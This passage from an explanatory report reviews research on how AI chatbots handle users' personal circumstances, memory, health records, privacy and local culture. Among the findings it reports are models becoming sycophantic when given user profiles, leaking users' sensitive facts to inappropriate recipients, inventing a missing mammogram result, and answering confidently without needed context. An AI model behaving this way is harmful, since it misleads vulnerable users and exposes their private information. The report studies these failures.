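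But the next step in the same answer is to pay off any debt with an interest rate above about 7% or 8%, and the answer ends with a question about his debts. With the profile, the answer scored only 2 or 3. A human adviser might well have been more lenient. The danger to Aisha is much clearer, even without a model judge.

### What if users say more about themselves?

People may mention some of these facts without prompting, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They took the facts in order from one of two rankings. Ten professionals per theme ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they themselves were to mention each one.

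Neither order closed the gap. With five facts in the question, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores without a profile. The facts narrowed the gap more on money questions than on health questions. For Gemini, the average gap fell from 1.88 to 0.71 points on money and from 2.14 to 1.32 on health.

The remaining gap is about one point, the same amount the judge could deduct for high vulnerability, so it is unclear whether the advice was still unsafe or the judge just kept making that deduction.

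The order of the facts made no significant difference, but the two orders were very similar. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for money. Users said they would mention roughly what professionals wanted to know, though they might not do so in practice.

Some topics may have no agreed list of relevant facts. Agreement between the professionals' rankings was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking and other risky habits, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

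The study covered only single messages, with three profiles per level of vulnerability for each theme. In practice, a chatbot can also learn about its user by asking questions, remembering earlier conversations or reading the user's accounts.

### Asking before answering

Before a chatbot can ask for missing information, it has to notice that the answer depends on something the user has not mentioned. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this from clearing up an ambiguous request. "I feel dizzy" is clear, but the right advice depends on facts about the person. Users can't always be expected to volunteer those facts. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which analyzes health conversations with chatbots, points out that patients often don't know which details matter.

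Models often answer even when they lack necessary information about the user. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. When a question lacked context that doctors considered necessary but contained no obvious signs of danger, the models answered inappropriately between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the time. When one patient described recurring hand tremors without saying what brought them on, Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice.

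For incomplete questions that sounded urgent, the rate was only 5% to 36%. The models seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information. Instructing them to ask for missing context and be cautious reduced inappropriate answers across the whole set by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

Results look better in other tests. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 was overconfident in 6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. These models are newer, but it is also easier to notice that half a message is missing than that the user hasn't mentioned an illness. The rates also depended on which judge scored the answers.

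*PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort reports of patient-safety incidents and lets them ask questions. When a case was missing a fact, the leading closed models asked about one question. Models built for medicine almost never asked. A small Llama model usually asked four or more questions but seldom found out what was missing.

In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) use a separate program, not the chatbot, to choose what to ask the user. The program uses a knowledge graph, which links diagnoses to symptoms. It finds the diagnoses that fit what the user has said, prompts the user for facts that would distinguish between them, and passes the replies to the chatbot.

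The researchers tested this program with five chatbots on 1,034 cases. The chatbots' first choice was exactly right in 58% to 71% of cases with the questions and in at most 11% without them. This comparison overstates the program's benefit, because the researchers had deliberately hidden the facts that separated the diagnoses, and the chatbots working alone could not ask about them. Always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%. Accuracy on the broad type of illness improved much less, from 75–84% to 89–91%.

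The program had mixed effects in a second test, which asked whether a food was safe for a particular patient. Claude Opus 4.8's approval rate for unsafe foods fell from 22.6% to 3.2%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 2.7% to 14.0%. More information about a patient can apparently also make a model more likely to approve an unsafe food.

### What a user's writing gives away

Asking users questions takes up their time, and the replies reveal more than the facts requested. Spelling, grammar and dialect hint at someone's education, first language or ethnicity, as a name can. A system might then rely on a stereotype instead of what the person said.

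The closest evidence concerns education and fluency. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models interviewed simulated patients and then diagnosed them. All the models were markedly less accurate with less educated patients, and accuracy also fell when patients wrote in broken language. In one case, a patient with little medical knowledge mentioned eating too much salt, and the model suggested general stomach problems. A better-informed version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask the crucial question about breathlessness.

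Part of that difference comes from what the patients said, so it isn't necessarily prejudice. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used automated checks to make sure that cases retold in patients' own voices kept the medical facts, and clinical models still lost accuracy. Even that loss could simply mean that everyday language is harder for the models to interpret. A direct test of stereotyping would hold the facts constant and change only the name or dialect features.

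*MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, sets a sensible standard: the way users express themselves may change the wording of an answer but not its medical substance. Guessing from a user's name would also be a poor way to get the most useful facts. The professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study mostly ranked income, debt, savings, health and family situation highest. Ethnicity and religion were not in the top five for any theme.

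### Remembering earlier conversations

If Aisha had told a chatbot about her anorexia a month earlier, a memory feature could add that fact to her question about losing weight. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such features usually work. Software extracts short statements from past conversations, such as "the user is vegetarian", stores them as text, and puts this text in front of the user's next question. The model stays the same and receives a longer prompt.

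Systems have difficulty using the right memories of a user at the right time. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 questions for which some stored facts were irrelevant, and those facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. Another 200 questions tested for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need an honest answer, and the median failure rate was 97%. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

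Another 100 questions required the model to use its memories. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these, while GPT-5.2 did best at avoiding the two kinds of misuse.

More realistic evidence comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students asked the researchers' chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from a student's conversations. They used another model to judge whether each answer included a statement that the person asking had done something wrong.

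A memory profile summarising the student increased agreeableness by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, which became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversations instead. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly changed how agreeable GPT-5.1 was, so giving a model information about the user doesn't have to make it more agreeable.

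In a related test, the students rated two models' explanations of political topics. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, since users are sometimes right. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

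Using a different person's profile changed little. This is good evidence that the match between the profile and the message matters, not just the extra text. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users were synthetic and the researchers had designed the messages to invite agreement, so the 7 points are not an estimate of the rate in real conversations.

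Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems could summarise user profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for correction. Always leaving them out would remove the one fact Aisha's safety depends on. A system could instead remember users' circumstances but not their opinions. This might not be enough, because Pulipaka and colleagues found the most sycophancy in cases that involved affirming a user's identity.

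### Reading medical records and other accounts

A chatbot can also get facts from the user's accounts, including some that the user has forgotten or never understood. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a feature in July for American adults, which excludes Aisha, who is 17. Users can connect Apple Health and supported medical records, and ChatGPT can then use them in any conversation, though by default it asks permission each time.

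*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much patient records help an AI answer health questions. The researchers, all at Google, matched 2,257 questions with anonymised records from real patients. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a basic summary of the patient's demographics (such as age and sex), conditions and medicines, and with full clinical notes averaging over 10,000 words.

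Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Average helpfulness was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the basic summary and 0.49 with the full notes. Ratings for safety and accuracy did not differ significantly, partly because most answers scored well on both. The helpfulness ratings may overstate the benefit somewhat, because the clinicians had read the record and could see what a general answer had missed.

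Automated raters scored the same answers at 0.18, 0.85 and 0.95. The benefit of records was about twice as large in their scores as in the clinicians' scores, which is another reason to be careful with the results of Kempermann and colleagues' model judge.

Records also introduced errors. Gemini sometimes treated old medicines as current or described events from years ago as recent. The automated raters found timing errors in 2.8% of answers when Gemini had the basic summary and 5.7% when it had the full notes. Gemini made up mammogram results when asked about a mammogram that was missing from the summary. Its answer to a question about treating red skin covered only causes that fitted the patient's recorded conditions, and clinicians flagged this as potentially harmful.

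Data from a watch or phone can mislead in a similar way. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* describes a test by Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, who connected years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT. In his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), ChatGPT gave his heart health an F, then a D after he added his medical records. The cardiologist Eric Topol was appalled by the analysis, much of which depended on a single measurement from the watch. However, *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) found that adding predictions from wearable data significantly improved a health assistant's answers.

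A chatbot may misjudge what the relevant facts mean even when it has them. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

### Keeping facts from the wrong people

The more a system has stored about someone, the more it can reveal. A doctor may need to know about a patient's depression, but a landlord doesn't. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect such differences when they write messages on a user's behalf. The study used ten fictional people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and tasks such as applying for a loan or writing to an employer. GPT-5, also one of the models tested, labelled which facts were necessary and which were inappropriate for each recipient.

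After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of a person's sensitive facts to someone who should not have them. After 40 tasks, it had revealed 9.6%, and when it did each task five times, 25.1%. The measure can only rise with use, because it counts a fact as leaked after a single disclosure. That seems fair, since a landlord who has read about someone's depression still knows about it afterwards.

With five attempts per task, the leak rates for other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o leaked least but also included only 44% of the facts that the recipients needed. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because the models tended to share either everything or nothing.

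Leaks also occur at work, where assistants search internal documents to complete tasks. Fu, Qin and colleagues found in *CI-Work* that leading models passed on sensitive information in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases.

Training can make a model leak fewer sensitive facts. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the CIMemories test on a small model, which leaked about 26% of sensitive facts over 48 tasks before special training and less than 5% after.

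In its announcement, OpenAI promises extra checks before ChatGPT passes health information to another connected service, but it gives no leak rates. The company says it doesn't use connected health data to train its main models or target advertising. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. ChatGPT can also create memories from those conversations unless the user turns memory off.

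Sharing less is a simpler protection. In Sayres and colleagues' study, clinicians found answers about as helpful when the system had the basic summary as when it had the full notes. A user who shares only a short list of conditions and medicines might therefore get most of the benefit while giving the system far fewer facts to leak.

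## How can knowledge of place and culture be supplied to a model?

Developers can correct a context-blind model during pretraining (when it first learns from large amounts of text), during later training on smaller sets of examples, or during use. The right stage depends on the problem. If the model lacks a fact, the fact has to come from new data. If the model has the fact but fails to select it, it only needs information about which place the question concerns. A wrong norm is harder to correct because someone first has to decide which norm the model should follow.

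### Leaving the web address in

The easiest change to pretraining is to keep the source information that the crawler already stored. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this with MAPLE, a family of small language models that they trained from scratch on English-language news from four continents. Each article began with lines giving its web address, country and continent. They trained a second set of models on the same articles without those lines and kept everything else the same, including the amount of text (41.9 billion tokens).

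LocalNewsQA, a set of 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries, was built to check whether the models used the extra lines. Most of the questions name the country, but 1,700 don't, such as one asking which agency publishes the census figures. Each of these 1,700 is paired with a second country where the answer is different. The model gets the question twice, once with each country and its continent written in front, and scores every answer option each time. It counts as switching if its ranking of the two countries' answers moves the right way both times. Ordinary accuracy wouldn't show whether a model switches, because a model that gives the same answer for both countries can still be right about one of them.

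When the prompt named no country, the two versions of each question were identical, so no model could switch its answer. When the prompt named the country, the models with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) switched answers on 6.04% of pairs if they were trained without metadata and 7.78% if they were trained with it. At 3 billion parameters, the rates were 21.36% and 24.13%.

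Tripling the size of the model therefore helped much more than adding the metadata, and even the best model failed on three pairs out of four. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the gain from metadata grew with model size, from 1.74 to 2.77 percentage points. Relative to each model's score without metadata, though, the gain shrank from 29% to 13%. Two sizes are too few to tell how the method would work in a model a hundred times larger, which the researchers could not afford to train. They also trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

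Even small gains justify including the address, because it takes up only a few tokens per document and cannot be added after training. Models with metadata also needed less text to reach a given prediction accuracy. On existing tests, the 3-billion model gained 13.5 points on everyday knowledge from different cultures, 8.4 on survey opinions and 5.1 on judging social norms. Those gains probably combine the effects of metadata during training and during use, because the comparison models seem to have had it at neither stage.

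The web address alone worked nearly as well as all the fields together. Country and continent labels helped less on their own and added little when combined with the address, probably because an address can reveal both the country and the publisher. Developers would therefore not need to work out a country for every page.

Metadata did not make up for missing text. When the researchers left one continent out of the training data, the models got worse at predicting text from that continent, with or without metadata. Adding metadata only helps a model select among facts that were in its training data.

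Training with metadata may also make a model perform worse when the metadata is missing. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiment with artificial grammars, models trained with labels did worse on short prompts that lacked them. MAPLE's single-continent models did not show this problem: without metadata during use, they still predicted their region's news better than models trained without it. But this result may not carry over to chatbots, because a one-line question may contain none of the many clues to its origin that a whole news article does.

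### Building a model for one region

Some countries are collecting the missing text and training their own models. India's largest effort is the government-backed BharatGen. Its first language model had 2.9 billion parameters, and *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports that over 25% of its training text was in Indian languages. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* puts the usual share in large mainstream models at about 0.01%. The developers also adapted the software that splits text into tokens to better handle words in Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages. The next version, Param 2, has 17 billion parameters and supports 22 Indian languages, according to Padmanabhan's *Most real-world use cases don’t need trillion-parameter AI* (2026).

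Training a model from scratch is by far the most expensive approach. Business Today (2025) reports that the Indian government awarded BharatGen 9.89 billion rupees, roughly $112 million at the time, out of 15 billion for eight companies. India is also paying for several other models, including Chariot-1, which came out in late November 2026. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes it as trained from scratch in India.

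Regional projects can save money by building on other people's work. Communications of the ACM gives two examples. Maritaca AI uses open-source tools to make models for Brazilian Portuguese, and the Masakhane Research Foundation's participants, about 1,000 people from 30 African countries, can build on open models such as Llama.

It is hard to tell how much better the Indian models are for Indian users. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no Indian-language test is widely used by the main developers, who mostly report results on different ones. One test, IndicParam, covers both Param 2 and a rival model from Sarvam AI, but some of its creators are affiliated with BharatGen.

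Countries also have reasons other than test scores to build their own models. Fabro Steibel, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, told *Communications of the ACM* that doing so lets people produce technology as well as consume it. Local control can also cause arguments about who governs the model and what it may contain. BharatGen's new advisory board has eight members, including two former military deputy chiefs, but no power to make decisions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. A state-backed model could be fluent in a country's languages and still repeat the government's position on a disputed border.

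### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of examples. To teach a model about a culture, researchers often take these examples from surveys. They give the model a description of a person and a survey question, and train it to produce the answer that such people gave.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a small amount of fine-tuning could help. They asked a Polish model, Bielik, and a small Chinese one, Qwen3-4B, to answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The test question was how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10. They then fine-tuned each model on the most common answers that the five groups it had matched worst gave to about 200 other questions, none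 of them about religion. This took fewer than 1,200 examples per model and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

Bielik's five groups were all American, and training reduced the distance between its answers and theirs by an average of 16.8%. But its answers for Chinese groups got 50% worse. Americans rate the importance of God at 6.7 on average, Slovaks at 6.4 and Chinese people at 2.8. The training apparently raised Bielik's answers for everyone, so its match with Slovaks improved too. After training, the five groups it matched worst were all older Chinese people.

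Although Qwen is a Chinese model, it was initially less accurate for Chinese groups than for Slovaks or Americans. Training it on the five Chinese groups where it did worst made it less accurate for four of them and raised the average error across the five by 13.9%.

Czolgowski and Iyasele see Bielik's improvement as evidence that cultural patterns carried over from other topics to religion. A general upward shift would also explain it, and a single test question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

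A much larger project, *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), comes from Sri Lanka. The researchers surveyed 205 volunteers in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They then used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the values, and machine-translated these into Sinhala. They fine-tuned three models on 120,000 of the situations and 50,000 general Sinhala examples.

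The test had 1,000 questions, each with two statements. The model had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable.

| Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Sinhala only, before (%) | Sinhala only, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (all parameters trained) | 61.0 | 86.3 | 49.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small add-on trained) | 64.5 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 73.5 |
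| Aya-Expanse-8B (small add-on trained) | 73.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 40.8 |

Qwen's gains overstate what it learned about Sri Lanka. Before the training, 18.2% of the smaller Qwen model's outputs were not permitted answers. Afterwards all of them were, so part of the 25-point gain comes from learning the format. The general Sinhala examples may account for some of the rest. Aya-Expanse got worse, although it did well when it could write explanations in its own words. A larger general model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 95.3% without this training. The smaller models are cheaper to run, but a developer who can afford the larger one may not need to fine-tune.

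Fine-tuning can change which norms a model expresses, but the result depends on whose norms are in the training data. The Sri Lankan training set contains no Tamil text, even though Tamil speakers took part in the survey. A value that only 51% of respondents endorsed would have been included as a Sri Lankan value, and every explanation in the set supports the value it describes.

### What happens to people who disagree with the majority?

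A model can get closer to a country's typical answer by ignoring everyone who answers differently, and some scoring methods reward this. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no. If the score is how often the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen member, a model that always answers yes gets 60%. A model that answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time represents the group perfectly, but its expected score is only

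0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how much variety disappears when models learn from survey data. They fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries and had them answer as people with a given country, age, sex, class and education. Alignment was the average similarity between a model's answer and the real person's. Diversity was the average difference between a model's answers for people from different countries:

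D = average of (1 − S(answer for person i, answer for person j))

S is 1 when two answers are identical. For answers on an ordered scale, it falls in proportion to the distance between them, so "agree strongly" and "agree" count as more similar than "agree strongly" and "disagree".

Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The diversity of their answers fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to 10 or less, compared with 37.9 for humans. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of the real respondents trusted such people somewhat.

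This score compares people in different countries, so it doesn't directly measure variety within one country. The study comes closer to measuring that by counting the different answers given to each question. Human respondents gave an average of 3.6, while the models gave between 2.1 and 2.7 before fine-tuning and between 1.1 and 1.7 afterwards.

Some of the lost variety may have been noise, because a model that answers at random also gets a high diversity score. A model could also learn that a group splits 60 to 40 but show only the majority view because it always outputs the most probable answer. Even so, a drop this large in every model is a good reason not to judge cultural fine-tuning by alignment alone.

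The damage is partly avoidable. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, trained a model on the differences between groups within a country. They took two descriptions that were identical except for one characteristic, such as living in a city or in the countryside, and compared how the survey answers changed with how the model's answers changed. With K answer options in order, the penalty is

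d = (1/K) · Σ |ΔF_model(k) − ΔF_survey(k)|

Here ΔF(k) is the change in the share of people choosing one of the first k options. Suppose moving from the countryside to a city shifts 10% of people from the first of three options to the last, but shifts only 2% of the model's probability. The changes in the cumulative shares are then −0.10, −0.10 and 0 for people and −0.02, −0.02 and 0 for the model, so the penalty is (0.08 + 0.08 + 0)/3, or about 0.05. A model that predicts the same answers for city and country people gets a larger penalty, about 0.07.

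A model can match the differences and still get the answers themselves wrong, so the researchers added a second penalty that pulls the model towards each group's most common answer. They tested the method for 14 countries on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the descriptions included one characteristic besides the country, the model's alignment score averaged 81.3 out of 100 before this training. Training only on the most common answers lowered the average to 80.3, and training only on the differences raised it to 82.7. Training on both raised it to 85.9, the highest average of any method compared, though a reinforcement-learning method did better in some places, including Ethiopia.

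The method needs at least ten survey respondents in each group it compares. It covers only sex, education, marital status and urban or rural residence, which leaves out religion and ethnicity. People who share all four characteristics still disagree. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Hu and Collier in which personal characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

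### Recording who prefers what

Preference data can keep more of this variety if they record who made each choice. Muthugala and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset published in 2024 that links participants' preferences about chatbot answers to information about their values. If a dataset records where its raters live, developers can check whether people in Jakarta and Boston disagree systematically, and train a reward model that scores answers differently for each group.

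Small groups are a problem here too. With 1,000 raters spread evenly over 50 countries, each country has 20. If a country's people are evenly split between two answers, the share choosing either answer in a sample of 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a result of 60% or 40% would not be surprising. Dividing each country's raters by sex and three levels of education would leave three or four in each group. Collecting several choices from each person helps to estimate that person's preferences, but it doesn't make the 20 people more typical of their country.

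Raters also have to agree to share personal information, and the chatbot needs some information about its user before it can apply the right scores. Modular Pluralism, which Muthugala and colleagues also cite, avoids a single average by combining several models that represent different communities. The theoretical case for recording raters' backgrounds is strong, but there is still little direct evidence that it improves advice for people in particular cultures.

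### Four ways to mention a country

The simplest method at the time of use is to put the country in the prompt, which Tao and colleagues found brought GPT-4-class models closer to most countries' survey answers. The wording makes a large difference. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four kinds of prompt, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic in Jordan or Spanish in Mexico:

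- the question in the local language, with no country
- the same question with "I am from Jordan"
- an instruction to answer as if from Jordan
- a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer

They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the survey answers of people interviewed in that language and, if the prompt named a country, in that country. The table gives the reduction in distance compared with the model's answer to the plain question in English, so a negative number means the prompt made the match worse.

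| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Switching to the local language slightly helped Gemini and made the other three models worse. Prediction prompts worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning the country had about the same effect. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's, because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

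The improvements look modest: with prediction, GPT-5.4's distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is not error, because the researchers compared the model's single answer with the answers of a whole population. If a country is evenly split between yes and no, either answer has a distance of 0.5.

The models did best on religion, and on countries whose values differ a lot from the English-language default, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high level of trust that Chinese respondents reported. GPT-5.4 improved only slightly for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for those countries were worse than its plain English answers. The models seem to have learned a rough picture of how countries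 differ, which is useful when the differences are large and well known.

The study also tested three regional models on their own languages, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at prediction. Airavata, a Hindi model, scored 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude but well below Gemini's 0.108. Jais, an Arabic model, scored −0.022, while all four general models improved on the same countries. YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 at playing a Russian but much worse at predicting what Russians would answer.

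Size may explain much of this, since Jais and YandexGPT have 8 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 235 billion. Locally trained models have done better on other tasks. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets was far better at finding hate speech in Nigeria than a leading commercial tool, and Chinese models beat foreign ones on a Chinese medical exam. Both tasks depend more on local facts and usage than on predicting a population's values.

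Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should change its own answer when a user mentions a country. Prediction has the advantage of leaving that question open, because a model can describe what most Jordanians would say without presenting it as advice.

### Local documents and written guidance

The most direct remedy for a missing or outdated fact is retrieval. The system searches a collection of documents, such as an education ministry's website, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. ChatGPT uses Democracy Works' data on American elections in a similar way. Developers don't have to retrain the model when a date changes.

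Retrieval itself requires context, because the system has to select which country's documents to search. It also takes on the slant of its sources, such as state media on disputed territories, and it can't find customs that nobody has written down. Retrieval has been tested less for interpreting culture. *The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) cites a method that improved sarcasm detection by up to 9.87% on a standard accuracy measure, but that result doesn't show that the method would work for Nigerian sarcasm.

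Achi tested written guidance instead. His example is the Nigerian Pidgin phrase "You don try well well", which is warm praise at a graduation but sarcastic when said to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time. Achi wrote 30 short items, almost all with a description of the situation, and asked three models to identify, among other things, the variety of English, the speaker's real intention and the risk to a company or public body. The models first had only a list of possible labels. They then received guidance that defined the labels, described signs of irony and included an instruction to consider the speaker, audience and situation before interpreting a phrase.

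| Model | Overall score without guidance | Overall score with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 64.5 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved. Its largest gain was in naming the variety of English, where its score rose from 33.3% to 73.3%, or 12 more items out of 30. Its score for identifying what the speaker meant stayed at 86.7%, perhaps because the descriptions of the situation already gave it most of the information it needed. The guidance may therefore have taught it Achi's categories more than Nigerian usage.

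Achi wrote the items, the guidance and the correct answers, and designed the method for a commercial media-monitoring product. The test had very few items and was run only once, so the small changes for the other two models could be due to chance. Still, the test shows that a developer should not assume guidance written for one model will help another.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Mainly fixes | Data needed | Cost | Evidence | Typical failure |
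|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata in pretraining | Unselected facts | Web addresses, which crawlers already store | Very low, but requires training a new model | Controlled tests up to 3 billion parameters | No help with places missing from the data |
| Regional model | Missing facts, weak command of a language | Large amounts of local text | Up to about $100 million | Few shared or independent tests | Larger general models may do better |
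| Fine-tuning | Wrong norms | About 1,000 to 170,000 examples | Minutes of computing for small sets, plus surveys and checking | Mixed, with large differences between models | Other groups get worse answers, and variety shrinks |
| Preference data with rater details | Wrong norms | Choices from many people who agree to share their background | High, mostly for recruiting raters | Strong in theory, little direct testing | Too few raters in each group |
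| Country in the prompt | Unselected facts and norms | The user's country | Almost none | Four large models, 13 language-country pairs | Exaggerated national differences |
| Retrieval | Missing or outdated facts | Reliable local documents | Moderate, with regular upkeep | Little testing on culture | Slanted, missing or wrong-country documents |
| Written guidance | Misread local usage | Rules from someone who knows the setting | Low | 30 items, with one of three models improving | Works for one model and not another |

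Adding the user's country to the prompt and asking again can help a developer choose how to supply local knowledge. If a chatbot gives the right school date once the prompt mentions Kenya, it already has the fact, and asking users where they live will help more than fine-tuning. If the answer is still wrong, retrieval is probably the best first step, because school dates change and an official page can supply them. If the chatbot's Swahili is poor, it would need more training on Swahili text.

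None of these methods can determine which norm a model should follow. Prediction can supply some of the local knowledge a good adviser needs, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not test whether it leads to better advice.

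## How can a system be tested for the setting where it will be used?

Any method of giving a system local knowledge needs to be tested. AI developers usually measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or pictures with agreed answers. A system with a high benchmark score may still do badly in a welfare office in Austria or a clinic in Thailand. How well the score predicts performance there depends on where the test items came from and what the developer tested.

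### Why a good score may not carry over

Benchmarks often come from the same kinds of sources as training data and have the same gaps. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) gives an example from facial analysis, where the most common benchmarks were mostly pictures of light-skinned people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a more balanced benchmark and used it to test commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs were wrong for less than 1% of light-skinned men but for up to 35% of dark-skinned women.

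Scores can fall even when the new test closely resembles the old one. Groh also describes researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two popular image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Leading models did 3% to 15% worse on the new pictures, although the old and new pictures had no obvious differences.

Groh introduced the term context shift for a meaningful change in how data are produced, such as who collects them, where and when. Statistical terms like concept shift describe how two datasets differ, which Groh considers only a symptom of such a change. For example, a statistician can detect that recent pictures of phones differ from older ones without learning that smartphones have replaced flip phones. Groh therefore recommends first asking what the task is, whom it is for, where, when and why it happens, and how anyone measures success. If the developers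 can't answer these questions, nobody can say which situations a benchmark score is supposed to cover.

Developers may test a bare model, while the public uses a product with added instructions, document search and filters. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks. It recommends testing the model and the product separately, because when safety gets worse outside English, the fault may lie in the model, the filters or both.

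The task a product gives its model can also change the answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. Each model answered every question on its own and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video script. The researchers compared each model's choices on each question between every two of these five framings, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons.

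The researchers checked one model, Llama 3.3 70B, for other influences. Changing the framing made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, rewording the question in 10%, and changing the amount of randomness in the model's output in 5%. A significance test of this kind flags about 5% of comparisons by chance, so the randomness setting may have had no effect.

All five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than their own average when they got the bare question, and less than average when they were writing a video script, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline.

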